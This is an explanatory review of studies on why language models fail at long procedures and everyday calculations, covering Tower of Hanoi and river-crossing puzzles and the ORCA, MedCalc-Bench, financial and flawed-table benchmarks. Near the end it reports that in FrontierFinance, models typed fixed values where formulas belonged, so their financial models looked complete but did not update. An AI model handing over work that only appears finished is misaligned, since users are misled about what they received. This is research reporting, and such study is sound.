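Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. Lawsen first argued that some solutions were too long to write out. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so the 32,767 moves for 15 disks would take about 330,000, and Claude had at most 64,000. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves, and reported very high accuracy from Claude, o3 and Gemini models in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged in a footnote that there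 were too few trials for a reliable figure.

The token-limit argument explains failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse in accuracy, since an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. The revised reply accepts that models failed well before the limit and suggests that they cut their answers short anyway. But with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, which cutting an answer short doesn't explain.

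The program test also differs from the original test in what it measures. The standard program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. It moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, then puts the rest back on top. Writing it shows that a model can set up the solution, but Shojaee and colleagues were testing whether a model could carry it out. They replied that allowing tools would not show this.

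Lawsen later said the reply was a joke filled with errors and not a genuine rebuttal, according to The Decoder. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen calls it "obvious satire" that readers took seriously.

One objection to the puzzle tests by Shojaee and colleagues was correct. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more actor–agent pairs and a boat for three people. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those cases, along with the Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks. They note that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

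### The puzzle in stages

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether length was the obstacle by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks. This rules out the output limit as the main cause, but the model still had to get all 255 moves for eight disks right, so errors could add up just as before.

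On solvable versions of the river puzzle, Gemini did far better than the models in the original study. It reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The solution takes 197 crossings, but it repeats one pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back, so no pair ever separates. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of crossings work and none is obvious. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

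*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make Tower of Hanoi moves one at a time through a tool. The tool blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, so the models no longer had to keep track of the disks. The models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they got stuck in loops.

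That is harder to explain as a bookkeeping error. A simple rule solves the puzzle from the start. Every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't involve that disk. The models did not follow such a rule consistently. But Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and each request included the full history of earlier moves, which may have made the models more likely to repeat themselves.

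### Simple steps, many times over

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long models can follow instructions when there is nothing to plan. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models answered directly, and all but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

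The chance of a mistake also rose from turn to turn, which the independent-error model does not predict. Sinha and colleagues tested why by rewriting the earlier answers in the conversation. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose. Qwen3 models with reasoning on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

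In a second test, each model received all the words at once. The table shows the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy, and the per-step error rate this implies if errors are independent.

| Model | Longest list | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

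Without written working, even the largest models managed no more than about six words.

Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah ran a similar test with finite-state machines in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025). The prompt listed every rule, such as "from cat, on red, go to desk", and the model reported the new state after each instruction. Larger Qwen models did better, but the largest, with 235 billion parameters, scored only about 50% on a machine with four states and five actions.

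Machines with the same number of rules differed in difficulty. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 100% accurate on a machine with 40 states and 2 actions, but only about 50% accurate on one with 2 states and 40 actions, although both have 80 rules. Samiei and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones. They describe the scoring in two ways, which affects what the 50% means. If only the current state had to be correct, 50% is no better than guessing between the two states. If every earlier step also had to be correct, it implies an error rate of about 1.4% per step.

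Performance also fell sharply when each turn contained two actions instead of one, but having the model write down the state between the two actions recovered much of the loss. This is a small-scale example of the gain from writing out intermediate steps.

### Reasoning, execution or test design

Test design explains the failures on river crossings that were impossible to solve and on Tower of Hanoi puzzles whose solutions were too long to write out. Unreliable execution best explains most of the other failures. Models also broke down on Sinha and colleagues' task, which requires no planning, so a model can have the right method and still fail to carry out a long procedure. GPT-6.1 Sol has since got nearly all of its thousand-digit sums right, which suggests that models can now carry out much longer procedures.

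Some failures do look like trouble finding a method. The three-pair river puzzle takes too few crossings for small error rates to explain the failures, and the looping models in Su and colleagues' study had a tool that tracked the position for them. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with the three-pair puzzle, so that failure was limited to particular models.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that execution was the obstacle in the Tower of Hanoi. It describes a system that fixed the execution problem and solved the puzzle in over a million moves without a mistake. The system gave each move to a separate model call and sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. It also discarded replies that showed signs of trouble.

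Suppose each reply in such a vote is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and there is only one wrong alternative. If the winner needs a lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in 970,000 steps, so the chance of completing a million moves without an error is roughly one in three. A lead of four cuts the risk to about one in 96 million steps and raises that chance to 99%. Sinha and colleagues found that voting over whole answers added little, so it matters that the votes came at every step, before an error could spread.

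This works because the Tower of Hanoi divides neatly into moves, and errors on a single move are mostly random rather than the result of a misreading that most replies share.

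## Calculations people ask for in daily life and work

Everyday requests rarely come with the exact whole numbers and fixed rules of puzzles and long sums. Someone may ask what a deposit will be worth after 18 months of weekly interest, or which dose of one drug is equivalent to a given dose of another. The answer depends on the rate, formula, units and rounding, and a model can get any of these wrong.

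### Five hundred everyday questions

In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five chatbots on 500 questions of this kind in October 2025. Each question matches a calculator on the Omni Calculator website, and that calculator's output is the answer key. The table shows accuracy overall and in four of the seven subject areas.

| Chatbot | All questions | Mathematics and conversions | Finance | Health and sport | Physics |
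|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 83.0% | 76.7% | 46.3% | 43.0% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% | 76.9% | 76.7% | 55.2% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% | 74.1% | 48.8% | 47.8% | 31.3% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4% | 66.7% | 44.2% | 44.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.9% | 41.9% | 50.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the benchmark's authors work for Omni Calculator, which benefits if people think chatbots calculate badly. Their marking was also strict. After allowing for different units, they accepted an answer only if it rounded to exactly the figure the calculator displays. A chatbot that gave too few decimals got one chance to add more.

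One problem is to calculate the balance after 18 months on a $50,000 deposit at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The correct answer is 50,000 × (1 + 0.05/52)⁷⁸, or $53,892.27, which Gemini and Grok gave. DeepSeek's answer was $53,890.45, Claude's was $53,906.50 and ChatGPT's was $53,908.65. These three answers scored zero, although the least accurate was off by only 0.03%.

Rounding and precision problems made up 34.7% of all errors, and calculation mistakes another 33.4%. Forgiving every rounding error would raise the five chatbots' average score from 54% to about 70%.

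Some errors also have a different cause from the one Herambourg and colleagues give. In one question, a 35-year-old with $40,000 saves $500 a month until 67 and earns 7% a year, compounded annually. The answer key gives $1,009,919.76, and Grok answered $1,056,211.38. They attribute Grok's error to a $48 slip in calculating the growth of the first $40,000, but the two totals differ by more than $46,000. Grok's total assumes that the saver deposits each year's $6,000 on the first day of the year, while the key assumes the last day. If each $500 earned interest from the end of the month in which it was deposited, the total would be about $1,031,000. The totals differ because the question doesn't specify when deposits start earning interest, and Python would calculate any of the three without raising an error.

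### Which errors code removes

In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured how using code affected each kind of error on MedCalc-Bench. In this benchmark, a model reads a patient's notes and works out a value such as kidney function or a risk score, using one of 55 standard medical calculators. After removing faulty questions, they gave the remaining 940 to Llama 3.1 8B, which answered them with written working and then with Python. Another language model labelled the errors in each answer, and its labels agreed with those of medical experts 73% to 90% of the time, depending on the kind of error.

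The next table sorts the errors into five kinds. The ORCA column gives each kind's share of the chatbots' errors, and the last two columns count Llama's errors. One answer can contain several errors.

| Kind of error | Example from ORCA | Share in ORCA | Llama, written working | Llama, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | Using √3/2 × a² for the area of a six-pointed star instead of 3√3 × a² | 13.4% | 757 | 776 |
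| Wrong or missing input | Counting a circuit's total current once for each of its seven lights | 4.7% | 609 | 846 |
| Wrong unit | None | 0.0% | 204 | 181 |
| Wrong arithmetic | Putting the odds of matching five of six lottery balls at 1 in 401,397 instead of 1 in 520,521 | 33.4% | 426 | 91 |
| Wrong rounding | Shortening a body mass index of 31.874 to 31.8 | 34.7% | 11 | 17 |

Using code removed nearly four-fifths of the arithmetic errors but almost none of the formula errors. Input errors became more common, perhaps because a program needs a value for every variable, which exposes missing values that informal working would hide.

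Code doesn't prevent unit errors because `weight = 154` is valid Python whether the patient weighs 154 pounds or 154 kilograms. The program converts the weight only if the model identifies the unit and writes the conversion. ORCA reports no unit errors, partly because it classifies a failure to convert a temperature to kelvins as a wrong assumption, a category that accounts for 11.8% of the errors it reports.

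Rounding is harder to judge because Llama made so few rounding errors. Python carries about 16 significant digits through a calculation, which prevents errors from rounding too early. DeepSeek's answer to the deposit question was $1.82 too low, and rounding the weekly rate to 0.000961 would cause an error of about that size. Python can also round 31.874 to 31.9, but the model still has to choose how many decimals to keep.

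If code removed every arithmetic and rounding error from the chatbots' ORCA answers, their average score would rise to about 85%. That is an upper limit, because an answer with a calculation error can also contain a wrong assumption.

### Supplying the formula

Medical formulas are hard to recall exactly, and Wang and colleagues found that looking them up helped Llama more than running code did. Its accuracy was 25.6% with code alone, 53.1% with the formula alone, and 64.7% with both.

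Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found a similar effect in a newer model, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6V. Adding the formula and scoring rules to the prompt raised its accuracy on 1,100 questions from 51.9% to 81.5%. The model could use Python in both conditions, though the prompts did not tell it to.

In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) gave models the correct formula and inputs to isolate the arithmetic. The models either did the calculation themselves or wrote a program for it.

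| Model | Own arithmetic | Program run by Python | Program, without formula or inputs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 75.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.5% | 90.5% | 44.7% |

The larger model gained 7 points from Python, while the smaller model's gain could be due to chance. A Mistral model scored 7.6 points lower with code. Removing the formula and the inputs had a much larger effect, lowering the larger model's score by about 46 points. MedCalc-Bench accepts answers within 5% of the correct value for most formulas, so small arithmetic errors usually don't affect the score. Exact calculation would probably help more if marking were as strict as ORCA's.

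The remaining errors in a sample of the programs came from unit conversions the model had invented and from choosing the band next to the correct one in a scoring table. Calculators that people had written and checked by hand made no errors on the 440 questions they covered, compared with 98.6% accuracy for the larger model's programs. In earlier GPT-based systems, purpose-built calculators cut the share of wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% and did better than a general code interpreter, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*

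A correct formula can also be out of date. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues raised concerns about 16 of the benchmark's 55 calculators, and newer guidelines have replaced four of them. A model that uses the current formula can therefore score zero.

The answer key has also contained clear mistakes. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the official calculators, including a misspelling of "liver disease" that silently removed the points for that condition from every affected patient's score. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automated audit flagged 279 of the 1,047 original test answers (26.6%) as likely errors. Scores on the original version therefore understate what models can do. Most of the 2026 results here use a corrected version, which still contains some mistakes.

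Krohn-Grimberghe also estimated how high a strong model could score. GPT-5.2 Thinking, with tools and the formula, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V got wrong in its best run. If it also solved every question GLM-4.6V got right, its accuracy would be 94.7%. Of the 58 remaining failures, 19 looked like faults in the answer key and 10 were ambiguous.

### Reading the right inputs

Even when a model has the right formula and reliable arithmetic, it still has to find the inputs. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) split medical calculations between two models in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*. GPT-5.5 looked up each formula and wrote one reusable program for it, which the researchers checked on eight examples. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model then read each patient's notes and filled in the inputs.

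This system scored 86.7% on the corrected benchmark, while the same small model scored 69.5% on its own. Zhong and colleagues cite a score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it writes and runs its own Python.

Of the system's 146 wrong answers, 80 came from errors in the inputs and 66 from errors in the programs or their output format. In one input error, a patient was taking atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol, but the notes did not name the condition. The small model recorded no cholesterol problem, so the patient's heart-risk score came out as 4 instead of 5.

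One of the program errors came up in a question asking for the dexamethasone equivalent of 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone. The program searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it used the conversion for cortisone and returned 4.89 mg. The benchmark's answer is 6.029 mg. The usual conversion gives 6.11 mg, so the key seems to have rounded the factor 0.0375 to 0.037. The program had passed its eight checks, and it would make the same mistake for every patient on hydrocortisone.

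Company accounts pose a similar problem because the inputs are spread over several statements and often go by different names. In *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to calculate 14 standard indicators from 95 annual reports of Chinese liquor companies. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-235B.

| Indicator | Direct answer | Written working | Code |
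|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow (one figure to look up) | 89.5% | 92.6% | 90.5% |
| Quick ratio (current assets minus stock, divided by current liabilities) | 13.7% | 49.5% | 81.1% |
| Days customers take to pay | 5.3% | 35.8% | 67.4% |
| Days goods stay in stock | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Average of all 14 | 45.6% | 59.7% | 67.3% |

The two indicators measured in days use the same formula, 365 times the average of two balances, divided by a yearly total. Code nearly doubled accuracy on one but left accuracy on the other, which measures stock, close to zero, so the errors on stock must come from the choice of figures or from the answer key. Code also made a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, worse at looking up operating cash flow, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 68.4%.

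The gains in the last column do not come from Python alone. In the code condition, the model first listed the figures and formulas it needed, then had up to three rounds to repair its program. Both steps could reduce errors in the inputs as well as in the arithmetic.

Two other studies of financial questions suggest how the mix of errors changes when a system uses code. In *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, a 2026 paper on answering questions from company documents, wrong calculations caused 38.8% of a basic system's errors. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) examined 100 errors by a system that ran its calculations as programs. Nine came from retrieving the wrong facts and seven from faulty questions or answer keys. The other 84 were logical errors, such as returning a signed difference when the answer should have been its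 absolute value.

### Tables with flaws in them

Real tables often contain missing entries, impossible values and mixed formats. Suppose a column of temperatures reads 21, 22, 999 and 23, where 999 means that the sensor was off. A program that averages the column returns 266.25 without raising an error, but the average of the three valid readings is 22.

*RADAR* (2025) is a benchmark of questions about tables with flaws of this kind. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had people repair every flaw that affected the answers to 154 of these questions, then compared models on the flawed and repaired tables, with and without code.

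| Model | Flawed table, no code | Flawed table, code | Repaired table, no code | Repaired table, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 16.2% | 46.8% | 29.2% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 35.7% | 25.3% | 67.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 18.8% | 47.4% | 37.0% | 97.4% |

Models with code were almost always right on repaired tables, so they understood the questions and could write the programs, but they were wrong more than half the time on flawed tables. Clean data without code was not enough either.

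Marking the flawed cells without repairing them raised accuracy with code by only 8 to 11 points, and those gains could be due to chance. The model still had to decide whether to correct a value or leave out its row.

Whether models noticed flaws also depended on where the flaws appeared. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found all the relevant flawed rows 43.9% of the time when they were near the top of the table and 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Zhang and colleagues therefore had models inspect five shuffled copies of each table, then gave them instructions for checking and repairing the suspicious rows. On the full set of 313 questions, this raised accuracy by 4 to 19 points over code alone. The highest accuracy was only 67.7%, from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

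### From test scores to everyday use

Users cannot infer from these error rates how often they will get a wrong answer. Herambourg and colleagues left out the most trivial questions, and 128 of their 500 questions are about physics, which is probably a much larger share than in ordinary conversations. The corrected version of MedCalc-Bench has 20 test questions for each calculator, regardless of how often doctors use that calculator. A fair estimate would need a sample of real requests.

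Herambourg and colleagues typed their questions into the chatbots' ordinary interfaces but also did not report whether the chatbots ran code, so the chatbots' calculation errors could come from unaided arithmetic or from faulty programs. Anthropic measures its own models' medical calculation scores with Python switched on, but a user's product may not have it.

Models don't always use the tools available to them. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) gave 23 models 118 vaguely worded tasks, along with a database of patient records and calculators they could call. The models tended to avoid the tools, and Claude Opus 4.5 got only 33.92% of the calculations right.

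Some failures don't show up in the final number. *FrontierFinance* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 build financial models, in which changing one assumption should update everything that depends on it. Both often typed in fixed values where formulas belonged. The result looked complete, but the totals could stay the same when a user changed the interest rate.

None of these studies tested the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon multiplied 20-digit numbers without a mistake in October 2026, so plain arithmetic probably causes fewer errors now than it did in ORCA. That test didn't include patient notes, accounts or flawed tables, so it provides little evidence about whether the newest models still choose the wrong formula or input.
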